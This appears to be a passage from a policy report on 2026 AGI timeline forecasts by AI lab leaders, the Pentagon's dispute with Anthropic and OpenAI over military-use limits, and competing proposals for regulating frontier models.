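Zuckerberg seldom uses the term AGI or gives a date. He told The Verge in January 2024 that he had no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of AGI, and in July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight". He used that word to mean a personal assistant that helps people pursue their own goals, which could describe products of very different abilities. Kahn reported that Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, told an audience in Davos that the large language models behind today's chatbots would not lead even to human-level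 AI. LeCun said this opinion had made him unpopular at Meta.

### Revisions from April to October

Over the rest of 2026, Hassabis changed his forecast considerably, while Amodei hardly changed his. The Shanghai news outlet 澎湃新闻 (The Paper) traced Hassabis's changes in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). In April he thought there was a very good chance of AGI within five years and saw computing power as the main bottleneck. He narrowed this to three to five years, give or take a year, in a conversation at Stanford (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026, transcript published 18 June).

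Amodei made his most carefully worded forecast of the year in his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws held for "only a year or two longer". The scaling laws are the observed pattern that AI systems become predictably more capable as developers train them with more computing power. His forecast depends on this pattern continuing, and he did not say in that sentence how likely he thinks that is.

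On 17 June Altman, Amodei and Hassabis joined the G7 leaders for lunch in the French Alps, where they also argued over who should govern AI. Manthorpe's *AI's most powerful bosses deliver message to world leaders* (2026) reported three timelines. Amodei expected AI to be better than humans at everything in one to two years, Hassabis talked of three to five years, and Altman expected "systems with astonishing power" in another year or two. Axios' *New global order* (2026) noted that the lunch was closed to the press. OpenAI released excerpts of Altman's remarks, according to The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026), but readers depend on journalists' accounts for the other two timelines. Both match what Amodei and Hassabis were saying in public that month, which makes the accounts easier to trust.

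The G7 leaders heard three forecasts, each for a different event. Altman's forecast of "astonishing power" in a "year or two" does not show that he agrees with Amodei, even though their timelines match, because no one could test whether "astonishing power" had arrived.

In July, Hassabis wrote in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that AGI was "probably only a few short years away". In October, he told the Wall Street Journal that he expected it in two to three years and was still "updating nearer and nearer".

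| 2026 | Leader | Forecast | Dates implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Amodei | One to two years | Early 2027 to early 2028 |
| January | Hassabis | 50% by the end of the decade; five to ten years | End of 2030; 2031 to 2036 |
| April | Hassabis | Very good chance within five years | By spring 2031 |
| June | Amodei | A year or two, if scaling continues | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 |
| June | Hassabis | Three to five years | Mid-2029 to mid-2031 |
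| July | Hassabis | "A few short years" | None |
| October | Hassabis | Two to three years | Autumn 2028 to autumn 2029 |

In January, the middle of Amodei's range was July 2027, and the middle of Hassabis's range of five to ten years was July 2033, six years later. The gap was about three and a half years if measured to Hassabis's 50% date instead. By October, the middle of Hassabis's range was April 2029, and the middle of Amodei's June range was December 2027. The gap had narrowed to about sixteen months, just over a fifth of the six-year gap and just under two-fifths of the shorter one.

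All of the narrowing came from Hassabis. Amodei said "one to two years" in both January and June, so his expected date moved five months later. Hassabis's October revision was smaller than it looked in headlines. With the one-year margin he gave at Stanford, his June range ran from mid-2028 to mid-2032, which includes the whole October range. He had also said "probably three to five years" in an interview in early 2025, so part of the movement during 2026 may only reflect how he phrased his estimate on the day.

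His reasons for the change are harder to establish. The Paper named progress at Isomorphic Labs, his drug-discovery company, as one basis for the new forecast, but did not quote Hassabis making that connection. It also still called him chief executive of Google DeepMind, a post he had left in August. A more likely reason is AI's growing part in AI research. In May he said that all the leading labs were focused on self-improvement and predicted "clear gains in terms of speed of your research", though systems were not yet improving on their own, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026). If that was his reason, he had moved closer to Amodei on the point that divided them in January.

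The remaining sixteen-month gap may not be a disagreement. Someone could consistently expect Amodei's country of geniuses at the end of 2027 and an AI that passes Hassabis's Einstein Test in 2029. Hassabis's definition of AGI may also have changed, because he included working robotics at Davos, but in his July essay he defined AGI only by the cognitive capabilities of the brain.

### What the dates imply for a law that takes three years

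Amodei wrote in June that Congress can take "several years" to act. The EU took a little over three years to turn its proposed AI Act into law, so three years is a reasonable assumption for a bill on frontier models.

Suppose a legislator introduced such a bill on the day of the Davos session. It would take effect in January 2029. Her adviser might average the two forecasts to decide whether that was soon enough. Amodei's midpoint was 1.5 years away and Hassabis's was 7.5, for an average of 4.5 years, or July 2030. The law would seem to take effect eighteen months before human-level AI arrived.

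But neither man forecast anything for July 2030. The law would come eighteen months after powerful AI if Amodei was right, and four and a half years before AGI if Hassabis was right. The legislator would do better to ask which event her bill is about. If the bill is meant to stop AI from helping terrorists design a virus, she should plan around the date for powerful AI, because AI could give that help without robots or the originality of an Einstein. If it is meant to support workers whom robots could replace, she should use the later date, because those jobs are safe until the robots work.

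Even Hassabis's January forecast gave her some reason to hurry. If his 50% chance of AGI were spread evenly over the five years to the end of 2030, it would come to ten percentage points a year, or 30% before the law took effect. He probably put more weight on the later years, which would lower that figure, but the risk in 2028 could still be substantial.

A bill introduced in late October that took three years to come into effect would do so in October 2029, at the very end of Hassabis's new range and more than a year after the end of Amodei's June range. On either forecast it would probably be late. In January, the difference between the two men's forecasts could reasonably have changed a legislator's timetable, so it was substantive in the sense used in this report. By late October the difference was no longer substantive, at least for a law that takes this long.

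Lab heads who agreed on when human-level AI would arrive still disagreed about how fast to legislate. According to The Paper, Hassabis said in the same October interview that rushing to make laws before anyone understood the technology well would almost certainly produce bad regulation, which he thought worse than none. A shorter timeline can be a reason to act sooner, but for someone who fears bad rules it can also be a reason to start with arrangements that are easy to revise.

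### Reports of the forecasts

In February 2026 one news aggregator wrote that Hassabis expected AGI to take "another decade". The line seems to come from The Atlantic, which had written that, according to Hassabis, "we might wait another decade for AGI". An aggregator called Briefly posted an extract of the article and added a summary in which some executives "expect a decade or more".

At Davos, Hassabis gave a decade as the far end of his range. The Atlantic's "might" makes its sentence defensible, although it leaves out the near end of the range and the 50% chance by 2030. The later versions are wrong because they present the longest wait he mentioned as the one he expected, or as a minimum. The simpler explanation for the decade figure is that it came from the far end of "five to 10 years", which also fits The Atlantic's wording better. But someone may have misread "by the end of the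 decade", which in January 2026 meant less than five years, as "in a decade". The two are easy to confuse, and Kahn's phrase "within the decade" can mean either.

The Atlantic also concluded that the leaders no longer agreed on the late 2020s. That was fair in the winter. By October, Amodei and Hassabis were both forecasting the late 2020s again, though for different events.

Another report from Davos, *AGI timelines, AI chips, and a race no one can stop* (2026), misquotes Hassabis as saying, "Even my timelines say we can get this right societally." In both transcripts, he says he wants a slower pace than anyone was predicting, "even my timelines", so that society has a chance to get it right. He was worried that even his own timelines left too little time, but the misquotation makes them sound reassuring. The article also gives 2030 as his 50% date "but a more realistic timeline" as five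 to ten years, though Hassabis never said that one was more realistic than the other. It opens by presenting the two men as starkly divided on whether the race should slow down, although both told Minton Beddoes that they would like more time.

Kahn's report for Fortune covers Hassabis far better. It includes the 50% figure, the five-to-ten-year range, his definition of AGI and a list of abilities he thought were missing, such as learning continuously and learning from a few examples. A reader could reconstruct most of Hassabis's column in the first table above from it alone.

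It is less reliable on the size of the gap. Kahn wrote that Amodei had told an audience that models "would replace the work of all software developers within a year", but in the joint session Amodei said that models "might" be six to twelve months from doing "most, maybe all" of that work. Kahn also wrote that 50% of white-collar jobs would disappear within five years, but the prediction Amodei stood by was about entry-level jobs. Amodei may have put it more bluntly at another event in Davos. The omission of "entry-level" may also be an honest mistake, since Gee's transcript leaves it out of Minton Beddoes's second question on jobs, while the World Economic Forum's includes it.

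Kahn's opening pairs Hassabis with LeCun as experts who asserted that large language models are not a path to human-level intelligence. LeCun says they never will be. Hassabis, whose company builds such models, said that "maybe" one or two more breakthroughs were necessary. Kahn does add that LeCun "went further", but the article still exaggerates a real disagreement by making Amodei sound more certain and Hassabis more sceptical than they were on stage together.

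TechRound made a smaller change in its account of the G7 lunch, writing that Amodei expected AI to surpass people in "most domains" within one to two years, where Manthorpe had reported "everything". TechRound's wording happens to be closer to Amodei's written definition, but a reader could not know that it had changed.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*, compared Altman with rivals who, according to the headline, expect it "even sooner". Altman said he would be very surprised if extremely capable models did not exist by 2030. This is the latest date he expects, so comparing it with other people's best guesses makes him look more cautious than they are, even though he may not be.

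### Whether short timelines serve fundraising

Critics distrust all these dates because a company that says it will soon build the most valuable technology in history can raise more money than one that expects to take twenty years. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that companies' constant talk of imminent AGI tilts debates about AI in their favour and makes the technology's current path look inevitable.

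The timing gives this argument some support. At Davos, Minton Beddoes brought up Anthropic's new funding round and called its valuation extraordinary. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei gave the G7 leaders his forecast in June (Constantin, 2026, *AI rivals Altman, Amodei, Hassabis head to G7 summit*).

But if fundraising explained the forecasts, the leaders who most needed investors should have shortened theirs the most. From January to June, as Anthropic prepared its listing, Amodei kept his forecast at one to two years, and in his January essay he allowed that powerful AI could be much further away. The large revision came from Hassabis, whose lab can draw on Alphabet's advertising revenue. Hassabis also has some interest in fundraising, because his drug company, Isomorphic Labs, raised $2.1 billion in May, but its investors probably care more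 about clinical trials than about whether AGI comes in 2029 or 2033.

Forecasts from the AI labs may be optimistic more because of who chooses to work there than because of salesmanship. Sean O hEigeartaigh, who directs an AI programme at the University of Cambridge, told Fortune (2025) that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to join the companies betting on them. They could therefore be sincere and still predict human-level AI too soon. He thought the possibility of it arriving that soon deserved serious planning anyway, just as a chance of aliens arriving by 2030 would.

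People without a lab to finance also changed their minds. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, reported that after a period of scepticism in 2025, many experts "suddenly began predicting that an intelligence explosion was imminent" in early 2026. An intelligence explosion is very rapid self-improvement by AI. This shift supports the lab leaders' dates only moderately, because some of those experts may have ties to the labs and the experts may also influence one another. But it makes fundraising unlikely to be the main reason forecasts moved earlier.

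The critics have a stronger case when a leader keeps moving the date for the same event, as Musk has done with AI smarter than any human. Some make the same charge against Amodei, but his 2023 and 2026 forecasts aren't evidence for it because they were for different levels of AI. In August 2023 he said human-level AI could be two or three years away, and he described a model that would seem like a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation. In 2026 he was still giving dates a year or two ahead, but for a country of geniuses, which would be much more capable.

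## Limits on military use: the Pentagon dispute of early 2026

In February 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted contracts that let it use Anthropic's and OpenAI's models for anything the law allowed. Anthropic refused, and the government stopped doing business with it. OpenAI signed a contract the same day. Some journalists reported that the two companies had the same limits on military use, and others described the dispute as a personal feud between Altman and Amodei.

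### From the first demand to the courts

The best account of the dispute's early stages is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin drew on both sides' emails and undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic let them use it for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but never for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon accepted those limits in July 2025, when it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million.

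- Autumn 2025: The department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. From 4 December Amodei and Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, exchanged emails and draft contract language.
- 9 January 2026: Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract. That month he also complained of models that "won't allow you to fight wars". A source told Albergotti (2026), in *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth jabs Anthropic over safety policies*, that he meant Anthropic's.
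- 24 February: Hegseth told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable" but gave him three days to accept. Otherwise the department would label Anthropic a supply chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.
- 26 February: Amodei refused publicly.
- 27 February: Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the label and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified systems within hours.
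- 2 March: OpenAI published extra contract language on surveillance.
- 4 March: Anthropic received the formal letter, which covered only national security systems and so was much narrower than Hegseth's post. That morning Michael had sent Amodei a new draft with the words "I think we are very close here".
- 9 March: Anthropic sued in two courts, because the department had relied on two different statutes.

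On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, considering the other statute, ruled 2–1 for the department. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says the third judge, Karen Henderson, dissented because Anthropic "did fall within" the legal definition of a supply chain risk. That would have been a reason to side with the government, so the summary almost certainly omits a "not".

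On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not answered by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree, based on three earlier cases. By then the department had announced that it no longer used Anthropic's products. Hegseth had already posted in June that the department had removed the company "forever", according to LaPresse (2026).

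### The limits, clause by clause

Amodei set out his two refusals in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes extracts from the rival contract and lists three "red lines" (uses the company rules out).

| | Anthropic's limits | OpenAI's contract, with the March addition |
|---|---|---|
| **Surveillance of Americans** | No mass domestic surveillance, even where it is legal | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data, "consistent with applicable laws" |
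| **Autonomous weapons** | No weapons that select and engage targets without a human, until the models are reliable and proper oversight exists | No independent direction of weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control |
| **Other high-stakes decisions** | Not among the two refusals | None that require a human's approval under the same rules |
| **Intelligence agencies** | Foreign intelligence work allowed | The department's own agencies, such as the NSA, need a new agreement |
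| **Enforcement** | Contract terms | Contract terms, cloud-only access, filters that OpenAI runs, and OpenAI staff with security clearances |

The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and Amodei worried that AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. OpenAI's first text required the department to obey existing law and ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of private information, which left it unclear whether the department could use purchased data. The March addition mentions purchased data explicitly and removes most of that doubt. It also goes further than Anthropic's limit in one respect, since it covers the deliberate monitoring of a single American as well as mass surveillance.

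But the addition covers only "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance. Anthropic had also feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and an accident of that kind would not break OpenAI's terms. A government lawyer might also argue that the phrase "consistent with applicable laws" means the addition does not restrict lawful surveillance.

The gap between OpenAI's stated limits and its contract is wider on weapons. OpenAI's red line is "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems", but the contract forbids this only where another rule requires human control. The Pentagon directive it cites requires testing and review of autonomous weapons but does not ban them. If the department allowed a weapon to fire without human approval, the clause would not prevent it from using OpenAI's technology to direct that weapon.

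OpenAI answers that its models run only in the cloud, while a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. That is persuasive for a drone that has lost its radio link. But a model in a data centre could still pick targets for a connected drone, and OpenAI would depend on its filters and staff to prevent this. The company also says the contract holds the department to current laws and policies even if they change. The published extract dates the weapons directive to January 2023 but gives no date for "law, regulation, or Department policy".

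Amodei's ban is stricter but temporary. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" and offered to work with the Pentagon to make them reliable. He said the Pentagon had not accepted the offer.

### What Altman and Amodei disagreed about

Altman and Amodei disagreed very little about which uses are wrong. In a question-and-answer session on X, Altman promised that OpenAI would not conduct mass surveillance even if it became legal, because "it violates the Constitution", according to Semafor. Amodei objects to autonomous weapons mainly because they are currently unreliable, and nothing Altman said suggests that he thinks they are ready.

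Altman and Amodei sounded further apart on who should decide than they were. Altman said that "unelected leaders of private companies" should not have as much power as an elected government, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman Answers Questions on X.com About Pentagon Deal, Threats to Anthropic*. Amodei also left military operations to the military, writing in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that no private company should be involved in "operational decision-making".

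The real disagreement was over whether a company may exclude a whole category of lawful use as a condition of sale. Amodei thought that it could and that the department was then free to buy from someone else. Altman accepted "all lawful purposes" and defined most of his limits by pointing to existing law. His promise about surveillance is a partial exception, since it puts his own interpretation of the Constitution above any statute Congress might pass.

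Anthropic and OpenAI differed most over enforcement. Lin found that Anthropic's limits were purely contractual. The company could not see what the military typed into Claude, and it could not alter the model or shut it down once it was installed. In a Bloomberg interview in June, Amodei said Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, and that such a use would not have violated either of its limits. OpenAI had kept control of the safety software around its models and argued that this protected people better than Anthropic's stricter wording.

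Amodei called that software "safety theater" in a message to staff on 27 February. After the message leaked, he apologised for its tone and said it did not reflect his "careful or considered views". Outsiders cannot easily judge whether he was right about the software, because the systems are classified and OpenAI published only parts of its contract.

OpenAI's arrangement also weakens the department's stated reason for excluding Anthropic. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, but Lin found that the company could not do either. OpenAI can update its filters while the military is using its models. The department thus gave OpenAI more technical control than Anthropic had, which suggests that its real objection was to a supplier refusing in writing to allow lawful uses, or to Anthropic itself.

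### The case for each position

Amodei's best argument is that Congress wrote the surveillance laws before anyone could analyse purchased data on this scale. A company that knows how its product fails has good reason to refuse a use until the law is updated or the product improves. He also said that, to his knowledge, the two limits had not delayed the military's use of Claude. The weakness of his position is that a supplier can end up with a say in combat without wanting one. Michael testified that in December Anthropic had suggested the department could call in real time to request an exception. The company may have meant this as a concession, but few commanders would want to make that call during an attack.

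Altman's best argument is that a president is accountable to voters, who can't remove the head of a technology company. If the careful companies all refuse, the military will buy from a less careful one, but a company that signs can build safeguards into the system. He also wanted to calm the conflict, and OpenAI asked the department to offer every lab the same terms. But he called the deal "definitely rushed", and OpenAI had to strengthen the surveillance language within three days.

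The government's supporters focus on reliability. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a critical supplier creates "operational uncertainty" when it reserves control over lawful military uses. That is a good reason for the department to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed it could do, but a much weaker reason to forbid every military contractor from dealing with Anthropic. OpenAI told the government that Anthropic, its competitor, should not be labelled a supply chain risk. Anthropic now argues that the September ruling exposes any American company to punishment for refusing a Pentagon demand, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

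The disagreement was substantive, because two labs responded differently to much the same demand. It could also lead to different laws. A legislator who agreed with Amodei would restrict what the government may do with purchased data, while one who agreed with Altman might leave surveillance law alone and require technical safeguards in military contracts.

### Musk, Hassabis and Zuckerberg

Musk and Hassabis signed a 2018 Future of Life Institute pledge never to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Musk's xAI still agreed to put Grok on the department's classified systems. Jeremy Lewin, a senior US official, said xAI and OpenAI had accepted the "compromise that Anthropic was offered, and rejected", according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department to deploy its AI models*. If xAI's weapons clause resembles OpenAI's, it permits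 things Musk pledged not to support. Lewin may have been right about the terms of 27 February, but OpenAI added surveillance language on 2 March, so Anthropic could not have rejected that language.

Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. It dropped both promises in February 2025. Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the new principles and argued in it that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security. The post shows that he accepted some military work, but not whether he would have signed OpenAI's weapons clause.

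Zuckerberg's Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies and their contractors in November 2024, making an exception to a licence that banned military use. In May 2025 Zuckerberg announced a partnership with the weapons company Anduril to build headsets for soldiers. Neither announcement set limits like those in dispute in 2026. Meta would have had trouble enforcing such limits, since the military can run open-weight models like Llama on its own computers.

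### Shared red lines or a feud

On 27 February, before OpenAI had a deal, several outlets reported that it had the same limits as Anthropic. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) and OPB's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026) both attributed the claim to Altman or his company, and it was true of the uses the two companies opposed. Axios also described the technical safeguards OpenAI wanted, on which the companies differed most. The headlines became outdated that night, when OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes".

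Fortune (2026) then reported that Altman had told employees the government was willing to write OpenAI's red lines into the contract, which "would be a major concession". The weapons clause OpenAI published the next day was narrower than its red line. Someone who read only Fortune's report would think the government had given OpenAI what it refused Anthropic.

Scientific American made the opposite mistake when it wrote that OpenAI had first accepted "unfettered operational flexibility" and later added "the very surveillance guardrails" Anthropic wanted. OpenAI's first text already restricted surveillance and kept its models in the cloud, and its later language still does not match Anthropic's limit.

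An AI summit in Delhi on 19 February gave the story of a feud a memorable image. The leaders on stage joined hands, but Altman and Amodei, standing side by side, did not. The two are rivals, and Amodei's leaked message accused OpenAI of "straight up lies". NPR's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) called the rivalry "bitter", but also explained that OpenAI had sought similar protections and later amended its agreement.

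But a feud explains little about why Anthropic refused. Its dispute was with a customer, and Amodei and Michael had been corresponding about the contract for eleven weeks by the day of the Delhi photograph. Accounts that focus on the feud also leave out Altman's remark, which OPB quoted, that he "mostly" trusted Anthropic and thought it cared about safety. Employees of OpenAI and Google later filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

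Semafor did better, because it identified the question of whether companies or elected governments should decide. But it overstated Anthropic's position when it wrote that the company seemed to see "a moral imperative in checking the government", since Amodei had told the department it was free to choose another supplier. Newser's *Altman to OpenAI Staff* (2026) reported Altman telling employees that they did not "get to weigh in" on whether a particular strike was good. Amodei published the same view of military operations on the day Newser's report appeared, but in a week of stories about Anthropic's defiance, readers could easily mistake Altman's remark for a disagreement between the two men.

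## Three plans for regulating frontier models, June–July 2026

The Pentagon dispute was about how far a company may restrict what a government does with its models, but by June 2026 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis were arguing about how far governments should restrict the companies. They argued in person at the G7 summit in Évian-les-Bains, France, on 17 June, and in a series of documents from June and July.

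### The lunch at Évian

Manthorpe's report for Sky News quotes all three men more fully than the other reports on the closed lunch do. In that account, Amodei called for a US-led coalition of democracies to control access to the technology and "isolate common adversaries" such as China. Manthorpe wrote that Altman "rejected this", saying that once guardrails were in place, "we must err toward ...".

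The word "rejected" makes Altman's remark sound like a reply, but Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) cites an OpenAI official who said Altman was the first chief executive to speak. He may have spoken again later, or he may have had in mind Amodei's essay from a week earlier, which proposed the same coalition. The Bridge Chronicle's *Anthropic, Google DeepMind CEOs Call for US-Led AI Alliance at G7 Summit* contradicts Manthorpe, reporting that Altman backed a proposal by Amodei and Hassabis.

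Politico's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026), which drew on five people who attended, stressed agreement and credited Altman with pushing for an international forum on standards for testing models. Some of the talk of consensus came from OpenAI. Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026) reported that its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters "there really is a coalescing" around a forum, and that the other companies did not immediately respond to questions. But President Emmanuel Macron of France also announced a platform where democracies would define standards, and Victor Riparbelli, who runs the British company Synthesia, told Politico that standards were the most realistic thing to agree on. Those present probably did agree to talk about standards, but that left open who would get access to the technology.

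In their written proposals, Altman and Amodei both use access to technology as a reward, and they seem to differ mainly on the condition for entry. Amodei wanted members of the coalition to share chips and chipmaking equipment with one another and deny them to adversaries. The coalition would begin with democracies, admit other countries that met its standards, and "ideally" end up including the whole world. Two weeks after the summit, Altman proposed a forum that would make the technology available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). OpenAI had also asked in early June for stronger export controls on chips. Amodei starts with a country's political system and Altman with whether it follows the rules, but even this difference is uncertain, because Lehane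 described the forum as a place for "democratic countries".

Five days before the lunch, the Trump administration had made Anthropic cut off foreigners from its newest models, which made access a pressing matter for people outside America. Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral, told Politico that nobody addressed this "head-on". Lehane, however, presented common standards as a way to ensure "continued access to the frontier models", which would appeal to leaders who had just seen how easily Washington could cut it off.

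### Amodei's plan and the aviation regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is the US agency that must certify an aircraft's design before airlines can carry passengers in it. It can also ground an aircraft type already in service, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published on 10 June, Amodei argued for a similar regulator for frontier AI. In 2025 Anthropic had asked only for transparency laws, but he now thought the evidence justified more, chiefly because the company's Claude Mythos Preview had shown that frontier models pose real risks to cybersecurity. Qualified third parties would test each model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could "block or deter" the release of models that posed unacceptable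 risks. Amodei limited this power to the four risks and asked for protections against political favouritism. His plan went well beyond Trump's recent executive order on testing, which was "formally voluntary", according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

Anthropic (2026) filled in the details in a legislative framework that it released with the essay. The rules would cover a developer that met two conditions:

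- It trains models using more than 10^25 FLOPs, or floating-point operations, the individual calculations a computer performs.
- It earns more than $500 million a year from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The computing threshold is a tenth of the one in SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, but the second condition would exempt most start-ups.

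Covered developers would publish and follow a safety framework, issue a risk report at least every six months, and publish test results when they released a significantly more capable model. Within six months of enactment, they would also have to start working regularly with an independent evaluator. The evaluator would see their most capable models and the unredacted risk report, and could publish its disagreements. To stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator, Anthropic suggested that the government rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones at random in important cases.

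The framework is much less definite about blocking models than the essay is. Anthropic wrote that "ultimately" there should be a way to block or deter dangerous models, then offered lawmakers a range of options and said they could begin with a lighter one. In the main option, an agency could act if a developer failed to publish its reports, if the outside evaluation was inadequate, or if the company's or evaluator's assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models, or limits on models already in use. Lawmakers could also require it to go to court first and forbid it to act on its own assessment of the risk. The FAA, which Amodei used as his comparison, can ground an aircraft on its own judgement, so Congress could follow Anthropic's framework closely and still create a much weaker regulator.

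### Hassabis's plan and the brokers' regulator

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private nonprofit that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. The federal Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. The firms fund FINRA through fees, and FINRA can fine them or expel them from the business.

Hassabis proposed a similar Standards Body for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July. Industry would probably provide most of the money, because the body would need expensive computing power and staff good enough to work at a frontier lab. Independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers would sit on its board. The body would define frontier models by their scores on benchmark tests rather than the computing power used to train them. The rules would then cover a dangerous model even if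 it took little computing power to train, but a developer might not know until late in training whether the rules applied.

Under Hassabis's plan, labs would at first voluntarily share models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, the arrangement "could quickly" become formal, and frontier models would have to pass the tests before deployment in the United States. Hassabis did not say who would decide whether the tests were effective. This gradual approach matches his later remark, in October, that rushed laws would almost certainly be bad.

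In its first stage, the scheme would be weaker than FINRA, because it would be voluntary and stockbrokers must follow FINRA's rules. In its second stage, it would be closer to the FAA, since FINRA mainly supervises firms' conduct and does not test every investment before they sell it. Hassabis's plan starts with the least compulsion, but it is the one that openly provides for slowing the whole industry. It allows the body to coordinate "a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if deemed necessary", though Hassabis left open who would order it. Amodei's June essay has no equivalent.

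### Altman's forum and OpenAI's blueprint

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear energy and sends inspectors to check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. It can report countries to the UN Security Council but cannot punish them itself.

OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, with authority over any project above a certain threshold, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA*. Altman repeated the idea at the Delhi summit in February 2026, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). In his Financial Times article of 1 July, he also named global aviation rules and international financial standards as models, so "an IAEA for AI" describes only part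 of his proposal.

The article is behind a paywall, and many people will know it only from reports. SiliconANGLE quoted Altman as saying the forum would analyse capabilities and risks and "serve as a governance mechanism over the labs", which commercial pressure might otherwise push into unsafe racing. It also noted that inspectors can visit an enrichment plant but cannot easily see what a lab is training inside a data centre. In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, the computer scientist Hall and colleagues wrote that the forum would be better than leaving each country to improvise, but they found what Altman had left out more striking. They wanted a global agency that was not controlled by a few companies or a few powerful states.

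OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), dated 2 June, sets out what the company wants from the American government. The blueprint does not carry Altman's byline, so it is better evidence of the company's position than of his own. It would make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, permanent. Once CAISI had the staff and equipment, developers would have to submit the most capable models to it for evaluation before public release. CAISI's job would be to recommend precautions, "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a deadline set in law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

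In 2023 Altman asked the Senate for an agency that could refuse a licence. Fifteen days after the blueprint appeared, he told the G7 leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine", in the excerpts The Star published. That statement is compatible with the blueprint if governments write the general rules and companies make the decisions within them. But under the blueprint, the lab would decide whether to release a particular dangerous model, which is the decision most likely to cause a catastrophe.

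### The plans compared

| | Amodei and Anthropic | Hassabis | OpenAI's blueprint and Altman's forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Models covered** | Over 10^25 FLOPs, from developers above a revenue or spending threshold | Models that reach set scores on benchmarks, updated regularly | "The most capable" models; the blueprint gives no number |
| **Risks tested** | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, automated research | Cyberattacks, biological threats, deception, evasion of safeguards, other serious risks | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; self-improvement |
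| **Who tests** | The developer and an independent evaluator, perhaps later a government agency | The Standards Body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | CAISI before release; certified outsiders periodically |
| **Who pays** | Government or a pooled fund for evaluators; other costs not specified | Mostly industry | Congress for CAISI; developers hire annual auditors |
| **Voluntary or mandatory** | Mandatory; outside evaluation within six months of enactment | Voluntary first, then mandatory; no date | Mandatory in the US once CAISI is ready; no date |
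| **Who can block a release** | An agency or a court, if lawmakers choose that option | Nobody at first; later, a model that fails cannot enter the US market | No US agency; the forum could withhold access |
| **Open-weight models** | Not specified | Covered if they reach the frontier | No separate rule in the blueprint |
| **Reach beyond the US** | A coalition of democracies with compatible rules | Foreign models sold in the US, then shared international standards | A US-led forum that rewards those who follow its rules |

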